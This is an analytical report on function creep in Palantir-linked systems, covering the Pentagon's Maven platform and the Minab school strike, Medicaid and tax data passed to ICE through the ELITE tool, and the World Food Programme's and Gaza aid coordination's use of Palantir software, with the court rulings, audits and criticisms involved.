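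The main official findings come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces carried out the strike and that it was an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the mission said that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site and had failed to verify it adequately. In the mission's view, the United States was worse than negligent in failing to update the targeting intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective, because it knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds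 to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, also reports that US officials never answered the mission's requests for information and a meeting, so the mission heard only one side.

The American position has been less clear. *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, published in The New York Times, cited officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. In May, Cooper told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that he also testified that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base. The UN experts found no evidence of military use of the school. President Trump said in June that he did not think the missile was American. The Pentagon had not released its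 findings by 26 November.

The most specific claims about data are allegations from anonymous sources. In CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites sources who say senior commanders bypassed warnings that information about potential targets was badly out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. One source also said a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

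These accounts do not establish that Maven held the bad record. Cohen refers to databases and The New Arab to a target-development platform, but neither names Maven. In March, investigators were examining whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame, and did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. O'Connor mentions reports that blame an "over-reliance on AI" among other things, but only in general terms. The record may have reached the planners through Maven or directly from an older database that Maven also reads.

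If the anonymous accounts are right, though, better image recognition would not have saved the school. One tool had detected the fence and the database carried a warning that its information was old, but the two were never combined. Data fusion is supposed to solve this problem, so supporters of Maven could fairly argue for connecting more systems. But the same sources say the warnings reached the commanders, and further integration does not help if the people in charge can override a warning because they are in a hurry.

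Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI which only copies existing military tasks can make the same mistake faster. He considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a person or a machine made the decision. That check has gone badly in this case. The military normally assesses a notable strike in three stages, and Cohen's sources say that by early July nobody had ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence. A US official disputed that this was a lapse, telling CNN that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. But only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with the people involved in the strike, while other commanders went on choosing targets in Iran.

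### Who runs Maven

As Maven's uses changed, responsibility for it moved around the Pentagon. Project Maven started under the undersecretary for intelligence, which suited software that analysed video. In 2022 the Biden administration split it in two. For the next four years, the NGA handled the work on imagery, including the image-recognition models that produced the platform's yellow boxes, while the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the platform's licences and managed its text-based functions.

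On 9 March 2026, nine days after the strike on Minab, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform to move to the CDAO within 30 days. His memo also made Maven a program of record, with its own approved place in the defence budget and the expectation of lasting funding. His reason was that "AI-enabled decisionmaking" should be the cornerstone of the military's strategy for command and control. He asked for options for housing Maven permanently in a possible new office for that strategy.

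The strategy, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), aims to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of every American military service and of US allies. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle-management platform. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2 and had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them. It also found that the services were duplicating one another's work and that few people knew the lessons of earlier experiments. The office was criticising CJADC2 as a whole, not Maven, but the memo has since made Maven a central part of the effort.

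Naming a programme in the budget helps oversight because Congress can ask about it every year, though members decide whether to ask about anything beyond cost and speed.

### Which of these changes are function creep

Transportation Command is the easiest case to classify. Its use of Maven is ordinary adoption by Koops's definition, because Maven's designers had logistics in mind, the command's own general wanted the system, and its intelligence chief talked about it at a conference. The relief work after Helene was also open, and the states had requested the help. But it could become function creep if the platform becomes "an enduring presence" for future disasters and national crises, as officials told Military Times they hope it will. "National crises" is a broad term, and which ones it covers should be discussed before the military has permanent data links with civilian agencies.

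The strongest candidate for function creep is within targeting itself. Project Maven labelled objects in video so that analysts could cope with the volume. The platform now ranks weapons and transmits the order to strike, which is a different kind of function. This change came about through additions that each seemed modest, such as another data feed or a button that saved someone from switching screens. People could have disputed it, as Google's employees did when the software only analysed images. Yet many of those involved were, in CSIS's words, "remarkably tight-lipped" until recently, and most of the public explanation has come since the platform was already being used in war. The March 2026 memo was an explicit decision, but it confirmed a change that had mostly happened.

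The Pentagon could reply that it founded the project to bring AI to the armed forces, and that ranking weapons is well within that purpose. This reply may well succeed under the legal test of whether someone has redeployed a tool without clear authority. It is less convincing under Koops's definition, because so broad a purpose would cover almost anything an army does with software. The auditors complained that CJADC2, the wider effort, lacks concrete goals, and without them nobody can say with much confidence what Maven's "proper activity" is or when it has changed.

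Machine-Assisted Disclosure is harder to classify. It added a legal and administrative task to a targeting platform with little publicity, and the fullest description of it is in a document that Palantir has not published. But the Pentagon knew what it was getting, and if the tool is only a better filing system for disclosure officers, it changes very little. It becomes function creep if those officers gradually stop making the decisions themselves.

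Maven was already helping to find targets in Yemen, Iraq and Syria, so the war with Iran did not give it a new function. If CNN's sources are right, commanders instead began treating a safeguard as an obstacle. That is closer to the process Naarttijärvi describes, in which a power loses its protections while its purpose stays the same. A review that looked only for new uses of Maven would have missed this change.

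## Medicaid and tax records in immigration enforcement

In June 2025, US health officials gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) personal details of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. ICE, a DHS agency, had had a policy since at least 2013 of not using such data to enforce immigration law. Unlike the Maven case, in which software took on new tasks, this one involved moving data from officials who pay for treatment to officials who carry out deportations. Palantir built the tool used near the end of this process, which shows officers where people probably live.

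### From a hospital form to an officer's map

Suppose a man who is in the United States unlawfully arrives at a hospital with a burst appendix. He probably can't enrol in ordinary Medicaid, but every state must offer emergency Medicaid, which temporarily covers lifesaving treatment regardless of immigration status. Emergency Medicaid accounts for less than 1% of Medicaid spending, according to an NBC News report reposted by MyAttorneyUSA (2026), an immigration law firm's website. The man fills in a form with his name, date of birth and address so that the state can identify him and write to him.

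The state's Medicaid agency keeps the form and reports his record to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme. CMS stores it in a national database called T-MSIS. An agreement of 9 July 2025 then gave ICE direct access to T-MSIS and a second CMS database, which together held records on more than 78 million people, according to *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit that followed.

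By January 2026, CMS was sending files to ICE. To find someone in a file, ICE has to compare it with its own list of people it wants to remove. The State of California's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) quotes emails in which government lawyers described the next steps. ICE would filter the file in a separate area and then "ingest" the selected people's data into its enforcement databases. ELITE could then attach the address to a person's record and put that person on a map.

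The clerk entered the man's address to get a hospital bill paid, and it might be that nobody checks whether he still lives there until an immigration officer knocks on the door.

### What ELITE shows

ELITE fills a map with potential deportation targets, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. An officer can open a dossier on each person and see a confidence score for the person's address. The score draws on data from several agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CMS's parent department. It depends on where the address came from and how recent it is, and the guide's examples include scores of 98.95 and 77.25 out of 100. Even a very high score does not indicate whether ICE may deport the person who lives there.

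An officer can look up where a named person lives or list who lives in a neighbourhood. Both searches use the same links between people and addresses, so the second needs little extra work, but the difference matters much more to the people on the map. A search by name starts after ICE has decided whom it wants. With a neighbourhood search, ICE can send officers to wherever possible targets are concentrated, and the officers will also meet everyone else who lives there.

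Palantir told EFF that ICE uses ELITE for "prioritized enforcement", which means finding likely addresses for specific people, such as those with a final order of removal or serious criminal charges. EFF cites evidence that ICE also uses the tool to search more broadly. A leaked user guide for "Special Operations" includes instructions to turn off filters so that the map will "display all targets within a Special Operations dataset". According to sworn court testimony in Oregon about ICE's work in the town of Woodburn, agents use ELITE to decide where to conduct sweeps, and it "pulled from all kinds of sources", including Medicaid data.

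The testimony is the stronger evidence, because a user guide shows only what the software allows. Turning off the filters might also matter less than it seems if the dataset already included only people with removal orders, but it would matter a great deal if the dataset held everyone ICE thought it might be able to deport.

In February and March 2026, however, government lawyers told the states that the Medicaid data ICE had requested was still outside its enforcement databases and that ICE had not used it in any operation. This does not necessarily contradict the testimony, because the lawyers were discussing data that CMS sent after a court ruling in December 2025, while ELITE may contain addresses from transfers the previous summer or from some other HHS programme.

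### From criminal investigations to deportation

For most of the time since 2010, Palantir's work for ICE served Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the part of the agency that pursues drug smugglers, human traffickers and people who exploit children. HSI agents keep their files in Investigative Case Management, the older system at issue in the Maine lawsuit. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir's Justification for Building ICE's Master Database* reproduces an internal company wiki that explains how Palantir moved from this work into deportation.

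In late 2022 HSI retired FALCON, an analysis tool that ran on Palantir's Gotham, and replaced it with its own tool, RAVEn. Palantir says FALCON had almost 3,700 active users when it closed, and that RAVEn had only a small fraction of that number by autumn 2024, after five years of development. Palantir had an obvious interest in that comparison, but HSI did return to the company. In early 2025 Palantir engineers spent three weeks in HSI's innovation lab building a prototype that showed the location and criminal record of people who already had a final order of removal.

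ICE then updated its contract for the case system to add three projects: helping officers choose and prioritise people to arrest, tracking people who leave the country voluntarily, and planning the transport and detention of those who don't. ELITE does the first of these and probably grew out of that project. The wider system is called ImmigrationOS, and *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026) puts its contract at $30 million through 2027.

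Palantir's staff wrote in the wiki that this work meant supporting tasks "substantially distinct from our historical scope", which is close to what Koops means by a transformative change. The goal was public, since ICE had published a procurement document about it and deportation had been a major issue in the 2024 election. But voters had much less chance to consider whether it should be pursued through a contract for a criminal case system.

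The wiki also contains the best argument for the tool. Palantir's staff argued that ICE's scattered and unreliable data endangered immigrants, and that a joined system could show changes in a person's legal status in near real time, including those in the person's favour. An officer who can see that somebody has just won the right to stay has less excuse for arresting them. The same staff accepted that "there will be failures in the removal operations process" and that the company would be unable to address many of the risks.

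### The first injunction

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, dates the instruction to transfer the data to 10 June 2025. A group of states led by California sued on 1 July, and the group later grew to 22. The states allege that CMS carried out the transfer in secret. HHS and ICE signed their formal agreement eight days after the lawsuit began.

On 12 August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily stopped HHS from sharing the suing states' Medicaid data for immigration enforcement, and stopped DHS from using the data it already had. He saw nothing categorically unlawful in an immigration agency obtaining data from a health agency. He objected that patients, hospitals and states had relied on the old policy and that the government had dropped it without working through the consequences. He noted in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (U.S. District Court for the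 Northern District of California, 2025) that the agencies had apparently not even considered giving ICE only the addresses of people in the country illegally.

American administrative law made officials argue for the new use of Medicaid data, which is roughly what Koops would have wanted. In November 2025, ICE and CMS each published a document explaining their reasons, and from then on the use was an openly declared policy. "Function creep" describes how the use began better than what it became, though a declared policy can still expand beyond its limits.

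### The December ruling and the government's legal case

The government relied mainly on two statutes. One requires any federal agency to hand over information about "the identity and location of aliens" when the attorney general asks. The other gives the homeland security secretary access to information that other agencies hold. The states replied that a right to ask for data does not give a health agency the power to release it. Judge Chhabria disagreed, reasoning that the right would be meaningless if the agency holding the data could refuse (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2025).

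Health-privacy law did not help the states much either. Its regulations have an exception for law enforcement, and the Privacy Act, the general federal law on personal records, protects only citizens and lawful permanent residents. ICE had concluded that the interests of people who relied on the old promise deserved "little to no weight" because they were in the country unlawfully. Chhabria called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but accepted their reasoning because courts defer heavily to agencies in such cases.

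On 29 December 2025 the judge allowed CMS to share five items from the suing states' records: citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. CMS could share them only for people who were not lawfully residing in the United States. It could not share them if it was unable to separate them from health records or from data about anyone else.

The judge blocked all sharing beyond that because he could not tell what the government intended. According to Axios' *Trump administration can share certain Medicaid information with ICE, judge rules* (2025), CMS had reserved the option of sharing more "on a case-by-case basis as permitted by law". The government said at a hearing that ICE could obtain data only about people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, but then wrote in a brief that the policy did not rule out obtaining data about citizens.

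The ruling protects only data from the 22 states that sued. A patient's privacy therefore depends partly on which state they live in, as CHLPI's *Medicaid Data Sharing with ICE* (2026), an explainer from a health-law centre at Harvard, points out.

The rule on separating data was stricter than it may have seemed, because the database might not have a field identifying the group the judge had defined. *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement*, from the American health-policy research group KFF, warns that if CMS holds the same data that researchers can see, nobody can isolate immigrants who are in the country unlawfully.

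### What CMS sent in January

Chhabria left his earlier, broader injunction in place until 5 January 2026. On 7 January, CMS sent ICE a dataset about millions of people, including people in the country legally. Another January dataset, about refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. These details come from an NPR report on the court filings, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026).

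The government's lawyers later told the states that CMS had provided data on "individuals shown in the T-MSIS database as non-citizens". That group is much larger than the one in the ruling, because it includes people with visas and green cards as well as people with deportation orders. CMS appears to have used the category in its database instead of the one the judge had defined, although this would not explain why the Minnesota file included citizens.

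The states spent more than two months trying to find out what had happened. They asked the federal government to confirm that ICE would not receive data about anyone lawfully present, so that they could tell patients. The government's lawyers answered on 6 February that having a green card or visa was "not completely determinative" of whether somebody was in the country legally. Five days later, when CMS had already sent the file on Minnesota's refugees, the Minnesota Department of Human Services (2026) told health providers that recent legal developments had changed how the federal government might use Medicaid information.

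On 20 February the lawyers wrote that ICE was still working out how the cases in this "large and complex data set" fitted the wording of the injunction. They had asked ICE to quarantine the data in the meantime. On 13 March they added that ICE could filter the data for people with final removal orders, whom the ruling plainly covers. But ICE has to receive everyone else's records before it can filter them out, and the ruling restricted what CMS could send as well as what ICE could use.

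When the states prepared to go back to court in March, the government offered to delete everything it had received since the ruling. The states went ahead anyway, partly because the offer did not cover data that ICE might have acquired earlier. Adlin (2026), in *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*, reports that the government agreed at a hearing on 30 April to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data. Chhabria warned that officials would lose the use of the data if they could not be careful enough with it. In late May, after the government admitted that the January transfers had gone too far, he paused the sharing. Kozminski (2026), in *Administration Update*, a notice for hospitals, describes the pause as covering any Medicaid data from the suing states.

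### The copy that went to Palantir

In July the government admitted that CMS had mistakenly sent ICE the 7 January dataset again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy and said nobody had used it for law enforcement. A day later, a broader search found that half a dozen users still had the original copy.

The states then revealed in a motion of 16 July that ICE had also passed the improperly shared data to Palantir. When they asked how officials had made sure that Palantir and other contractors had purged it, they were told that ICE had shared the data over a Microsoft Teams chat and that it was no longer there. A document from the case appears to show ICE staff asking Palantir to delete the file. Palantir did not immediately respond when Joffe-Block asked whether it had done so.

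Removing a file from a chat does not delete copies people have already saved. Foundry's controls could not help either, because this file was shared through ordinary office software. The episode therefore gives some support to Palantir's case for a single well-governed platform, though such a platform would not have stopped CMS from releasing the records.

While these disclosures were coming out, the Justice Department asked Chhabria to expand what ICE could receive, potentially to data on every immigrant without some form of permanent status. On 3 September he ruled that ICE could not have data about people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He was also sceptical about giving ICE data on two groups with temporary protection, saying, "I don't understand the magic of permanently in that context." The groups are people whose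 deportation the government has deferred under DACA, a programme for immigrants who came to the country as children, and people with Temporary Protected Status, which the government grants when conditions in their home countries make return unsafe.

The judge told the two sides to agree on terms that would protect people in the country lawfully but temporarily. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that he was unsure how the injunction should apply to people with DACA status. As of early December 2026, no agreement or final judgment had been reported.

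Other benefit programmes may have less protection. A federal judge in New York refused to block an HHS plan to share aid recipients' information with DHS and other agencies, because the nonprofits that sued had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm (Law360, *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*).

### Tax records

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long collected taxes from immigrants without legal status, so it holds many of their addresses. In April 2025, it agreed to help ICE find some of these immigrants. ICE requested addresses for 1.28 million people, and that August the IRS provided them for about 47,000, or just under 4%.

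In November 2025 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly in Washington blocked the sharing, finding that it probably violated tax confidentiality law, which lets the IRS disclose some information for criminal investigations only if the requesting agency meets certain conditions. Judges also blocked the sharing of food-aid recipients' data, according to a news report that MyAttorneyUSA (2026) reposted. In February 2026, however, a federal appeals court declined to block the tax agreement in a separate case.

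The tax arrangement was better designed than the Medicaid one in one respect. ICE sent the IRS a list of names and the IRS looked for matches, so ICE did not receive a file on millions of people it had never asked about. CMS could handle Medicaid requests the same way. Wrong matches would still occur, and ICE could still submit a very long list, but the records of everyone not on the list would stay at CMS.

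Tax records also started with stronger legal protection. Congress made them confidential by statute, with specific exceptions, whereas Medicaid patients relied largely on an ICE policy that officials could withdraw without legislation.

### The order against information silos

President Trump's executive order of 20 March 2025 told agency heads to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records within and between federal agencies. Its stated aims were to reduce waste and fraud and to end "bureaucratic duplication and inefficiency". There is a reasonable case for sharing, since agencies that cannot compare records may pay the same claim twice, and people who deal with several agencies have to supply the same information repeatedly.

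The order applies only as far as existing law allows, so its legal effect on purpose limitation is probably smaller than Papers, Please! suggests. Chhabria's December ruling rests on statutes and does not mention the order. The order's practical effect may be greater, because officials now have to justify withholding a file, rather than releasing it, to superiors who have instructions from the president.

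### Palantir's defence and its critics

Palantir's general position is that its customers control the data. "We act as a data processor, not a data controller," the company wrote in a 2020 blog post quoted in the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *As Palantir's Role in Government Grows* (2025). It told EFF that its part in ELITE was "data integration", which lets ICE bring in sources the agency can already access. On this view, ICE and the courts must decide whether ICE may use Medicaid addresses, and a software company should not overrule them.

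This argument has some merit, since few people would want a supplier to decide which laws a government agency may enforce. But EFF calls it a legal answer to a question about human rights. Palantir has publicly embraced the UN's principles on business and human rights, and says that its legal duties are only "the floor" for its own assessment of risks. When EFF asked what reports of misuse Palantir had received from its work with ICE and what it had changed as a result, the company gave no specific examples. EFF wants Palantir to end the contract. The NYU centre asks for less, suggesting that Palantir write permitted uses into its contracts, monitor customers' behaviour and terminate the contracts of those who misuse the tools.

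EFF also complains that Palantir never identified a lawful basis for using Medicaid data in this way. This complaint is too broad, because the December ruling provides one for the addresses of people in the country unlawfully. EFF is not neutral, since it joined a brief supporting the states, according to EPIC's *States Secure Injunction Against HHS Medicaid Data Sharing with DHS* (2025). EFF cites reporting that nearly one in five ICE arrests were street arrests of Latino people with neither a criminal record nor a removal order. This suggests that ICE's enforcement reaches well beyond the priorities Palantir describes, but it does not show that ELITE led officers to those people.

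The July filings raise a harder problem for Palantir's defence, because the company received data that ICE had no right to hold. A supplier that only follows instructions cannot tell a lawful file from an unlawful one, since the two can have the same columns. To avoid this, Palantir would have to ask where each new dataset came from and which law permits the transfer, and refuse the file if ICE could not answer.

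### What a court can undo

An agency can't fully comply with a court order to delete a file until it finds every copy. After ICE discovered the leftover copies in July, Alberto Briseno, a section chief at HSI, told the court that he knew of no others. He also said it was technically difficult to promise that "every possible variation of the file has been searched for and located". This is plausible, because a search for the original file will miss a version that somebody has renamed, cut down to one state or pasted into another spreadsheet.

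Data that has entered Foundry may be easier to trace. If an address from Medicaid has updated a person's record, an engineer could in principle use the platform's log of data sources to find the change and reverse it. Doing so would not remove the address from copies outside the platform, such as an officer's notes or an exported list, and it could not undo an arrest.

A ban on use avoids the need to find every copy of the data. Chhabria's December order bars DHS from using any Medicaid data outside the permitted categories, including data it already had. But somebody has to notice when officers break such a ban. A man arrested at home will not usually know whether ICE got his address from a hospital form, a driving licence or a neighbour. ELITE's records of its sources might show this, but the states would have to obtain them. In March the states asked for documents on how the government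 was carrying out the order, with monthly updates. The transfer to Palantir came to light through the exchange of evidence in this case.

The court can also withhold future data from ICE, as Chhabria did in May. This is probably his strongest power, since ICE needs new addresses as people move. The risk of losing future data gives the government a reason to be careful, whereas an order to delete last year's file does not.

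In the summer of 2025, before the first injunction, state Medicaid officials and health providers testified that immigrants were dropping their coverage and avoiding emergency and preventive care. KFF expects the data sharing to make immigrant families more reluctant to seek care, including for children who are US citizens. The states told the court in July that each new violation made it harder to promise anyone that their records were safe.

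## Aid agencies on software that armed forces also use

Like hospitals, aid agencies need people to trust them with personal details, but in a war they also need the trust of armed groups. Humanitarian neutrality, the moral principle that an agency takes no side in a conflict, helps them earn that trust. A checkpoint commander is more likely to let a convoy of flour through if he believes that the flour will go to hungry civilians and that the drivers won't report what they see. If he doubts either, he can turn the lorries back or order his men to fire on them.

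The commander's decision depends on what he believes, so an agency can lose access without having done anything wrong. He may learn that the agency plans its deliveries on software from a company that also works for the army bombing him. The agency's records may be completely separate from the army's, but he can't check, and he has little reason to take the company's word. People who need food may have the same worry when an agency asks for their names. Kornweitz's point about uses that people merely fear applies to them as well as to the commander.

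### The World Food Programme's partnership with Palantir

The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began a pilot project with Palantir in 2017 and announced a larger partnership on 5 February 2019. Press reports valued the deal at $45 million over five years. Global Digital Justice Forum's *DROP PALANTIR* (2026), an open letter urging WFP to stop working with the company, describes the deal as a pro bono agreement, so the $45 million was apparently the value of Palantir's donation. WFP also contracted for $2.5 million of related support between 2017 and 2024.

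The pilot supported Optimus, WFP's tool for planning what food to buy and where. Optimus shows the nutritional value, source, delivery time and cost of different foods, so a planner can compare every option at once. In Iraq it helped staff cut the cost of a food basket by more than 10%, without making the food less nutritious, through small changes such as replacing one commodity with a similar one. WFP reported savings of more than $30 million from Optimus and hoped for as much as $100 million a year.

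Under the 2019 partnership, Palantir's Foundry software was to combine data from across the World Food Programme (WFP), which at the time fed some 90 million people in about 80 countries. WFP used Foundry to build DOTS, a platform that helps staff anticipate problems and work around them. WFP has since credited organisations like Palantir with saving enough money to feed another 2 million people for a year.

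### The objections in 2019

Three days after WFP's deal with Palantir was announced, Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019), signed by 65 organisations and individuals, warned that it could seriously damage the agency's reputation and undermine the rights of the people it fed. Privacy International, one of the signatories, argued on neutrality grounds in *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* that Palantir is closely associated with a state that is a party to many of the conflicts in which WFP works. It added that this was not a criticism of American foreign policy.

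The United States has also long been WFP's largest donor, so a suspicious commander already had grounds for doubt before Palantir arrived. The software gives him a more specific reason to worry than donations of money or grain do, because it holds records of where the agency goes and whom it finds there.

Nathaniel Raymond, Laura Walker McDonald and Rahul Chandran, who worked on humanitarian policy and technology, wrote in *The WFP and Palantir controversy should be a wake-up call* (2019) that the World Food Programme (WFP) seemed to be taking the right steps towards transparency and that the problem was bigger than one agreement. They did not ask WFP to cancel its agreement with Palantir. They wanted aid agencies to regulate such deals collectively, with independent reviews and close scrutiny of licence terms. They also suggested "status of data" agreements, modelled on the agreements that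 govern peacekeeping forces in a host country.

Their most useful proposal was probably a public, independent process for handling data incidents across the whole sector. They reasoned that agencies cannot avoid doing harm unless they know what the harm is. Such a process would also have given critics and defenders of the partnership some evidence to debate.

### What supply records reveal without names

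WFP's main answer to its critics is that Palantir's software holds no data about individual recipients. It gave this assurance in 2019, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*. Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security analysis, later told a UN committee that the software processed "no beneficiary data, no personal identifying information". Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership*, a 2026 comment, says the platform contains data on recipients "in aggregate form", meaning as totals.

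Both descriptions can be true, but totals can still show where a vulnerable group is. In an invented example, an agency gives each person 15 kg of food a month and delivers some of it to an abandoned brickworks.

| Delivery record | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| 6,000 kg of food a month | About 400 people live there |
| 60 monthly packs of food for infants | About 60 of them are infants |
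| First delivery on 3 March, two days after fighting in a nearby town | Most of them probably fled that town |
| In June the delivery falls by 3,000 kg and another site's rises by 3,000 kg | About 200 people have probably moved there |

If most people in the town belonged to one religious minority, the reader now knows where several hundred members of that minority are sheltering and where half of them went next. Deleting names does not prevent this, because the place and date identify the group. Raymond and his co-authors asked agencies to protect "group privacy" as well as individual privacy because of this kind of risk.

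The agency could show its analysts only district totals or delay the figures by a month. Either change would make the inference much weaker, but the lorry driver still needs today's exact address, so somebody has to be able to see it.

An army with drones can often find 400 people in a brickworks by itself, and agencies commonly give armed forces the coordinates of their sites so that nobody bombs them by mistake. The records would be more useful to an army when a group is small or well hidden, or when the army wants the history of hundreds of sites at once. The Global Digital Justice Forum also raises the possibility that data on roads, obstacles and food supplies could help someone restrict civilians' access to food, though it acknowledges that there is "currently no proof" of this having happened.

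WFP's assurance may also be getting harder to keep. The agency registers recipients in a separate system, SCOPE, which held 63.8 million identities in 2021, according to The African Mirror. In June 2026, Tech for Bad, a campaign against close ties between aid agencies and technology companies, found that WFP's reporting lists DOTS among the applications used with SCOPE, for "data reconciliation". This does not disprove the assurance, because the phrase could mean comparing the amount of food sent with the amount handed out, which needs only totals.

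In 2024, WFP's supply-chain division also took over identity management and cash payments. An independent evaluation of WFP's supply chain (WFP, 2026) recommends making the main logistics and programme platforms work together by December 2026. This is a sensible way to reduce manual work, but it also means that the separation between records of food and records of people will depend more on how staff configure the systems and less on the systems being hard to connect. Function creep could therefore occur at WFP without anyone deciding to give Palantir's software personal data.

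### What became of the partnership

WFP kept working with Palantir and expanded its use of the company's software. DOTS now covers most of the agency's global logistics. Tech for Bad's *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), a petition that draws on an investigation by France 24 and PassBlue, gives August 2026 as the expected date for WFP to sign a new five-year contract. The open letter that followed in September dates the renewal to July.

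A year earlier, in a leaked report from August 2025, WFP's internal auditors had rated the partnership's failures in privacy and risk management "high priority" and found that WFP had not adequately addressed privacy concerns from its own staff and from outsiders. They also found no clearly defined exit strategy, and this was still unresolved as the renewal approached, according to Kimery (2026), in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks*. These findings deserve more weight than the campaigners' arguments because the auditors work for WFP and could see documents that outsiders can't.

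A legal audit in 2020 reportedly flagged a term in WFP's contract that let Palantir "utilise data for performance improvement". WFP has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether the term is still there or what it covers. If it lets Palantir use aid data to improve Foundry, military customers could benefit without seeing any aid records.

On the evidence so far, WFP and the armed forces share a supplier and software. Palantir says each customer's copy is separate, and critics have published no evidence of a shared installation or shared data. The campaigners' strongest evidence concerns weak governance and the appearance of taking sides, which are good reasons for concern even if the armed forces have never used DOTS.

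### Better logistics and the lack of alternatives

The case for the partnership is that better logistics feed more people. Cheney (2019) describes aid organisations as trying to avoid both the "misuse" and the "missed use" of data. If an agency rejects a good planning tool to avoid a risk to its records, some people may go hungry who would otherwise have eaten, and nobody will be able to identify them.

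Savings matter more as money runs short. WFP's resources fell from $14.2 billion in 2022 to $9.8 billion in 2024, and saving 1% of the 2024 total would free $98 million. But software can make up for only part of such a shortfall. WFP still had DOTS in 2024, yet it reached only 90 million people in emergencies that year, down from nearly 160 million in 2022.

The 2026 evaluation partly supports the case. Its evaluators interviewed more than 250 people and found that digital tools had simplified staff's work and made deliveries more efficient. Food also took an average of 2.68 days, instead of 3.63, to get from WFP's warehouses to the organisations that distribute it. But costs depended most on the strength of a country's own markets and systems. The evaluators also found the agency's tools fragmented, with some country offices making their own spreadsheets because the official tools did not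 meet their needs. They never mention Palantir and cite DOTS only as the source of some food-safety figures, so their findings do not show how much of the improvement came from Palantir's software.

Defenders can also argue that aid agencies have few alternatives. Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, complain that humanitarian work relies too heavily on technology from a few private companies, and on a single company for satellite internet. Their criticism also helps explain why an agency cannot easily switch. WFP would struggle to finance its own platform because 71% of its grants last less than two years.

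This argument is weaker for logistics than for satellites. Many companies sell supply-chain software, and a supplier without military customers could do much of the same work at less risk to WFP's neutrality. Such a supplier would find it hard to compete with a donation worth $45 million, though, and WFP would have to buy the software with money it could otherwise spend on food.

### Aid coordination for Gaza

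In Gaza, the American military helps coordinate aid. On 17 October 2025 it set up the Civil-Military Coordination Center in Kiryat Gat, in southern Israel, to help carry out President Trump's peace plan. By 11 December, the centre had helped move more than 30,000 lorryloads of aid and commercial goods into Gaza, according to CENTCOM's *CMCC Achieves Gaza Support Milestone, Welcomes More Partners* (2025).

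There is good evidence that Palantir's software was at the centre. Who Profits, a research group that tracks companies' involvement in the Israeli occupation, records American and German military personnel in front of a screen displaying it there in November 2025. *AI-powered surveillance firms are gunning for a share of the Gaza spoils* (2025), a +972 Magazine article, also reports that Palantir was present. The magazine reviewed documents that assigned a "Maven Field Service Representative" from the company to the centre. The job title suggests a connection with Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform, but does not show what the representative did or whether anyone put aid records into it.

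The claim that Palantir helps to run the aid effort rests on anonymous sources. In a Drop Site News report quoted by IMEMC, three people from the diplomatic community inside the centre said that the company had a permanent desk there and provided the technology for tracking the delivery and distribution of aid. Other evidence makes this plausible. There is less support for the claim that Palantir and Dataminr, another AI company at the centre, will have a central role in running Gaza after the war. This is a reported plan, and the companies' presence at the centre does not show that they will get the work.

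Palantir also supplies the platform for a joint American and Israeli military intelligence centre in Kiryat Gat, according to Intelligence Online's *Barbaricum, les petites mains de Palantir pour épauler le renseignement sur Gaza* (2026). Staff from the contractor Barbaricum operate the software. Palantir has had a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry since January 2024.

The aid and military work in Gaza therefore share a supplier, and probably software as well. It is not publicly known whether they share an installation or data. The data question also differs from the one at WFP, because soldiers who coordinate lorries have to see some aid records. The same was true of the soldiers who helped after Hurricane Helene, but they were not working alongside a party to a war. In Gaza, the important safeguard would be a rule against passing those records to intelligence staff, along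 with some way for aid agencies to check that people obey it.

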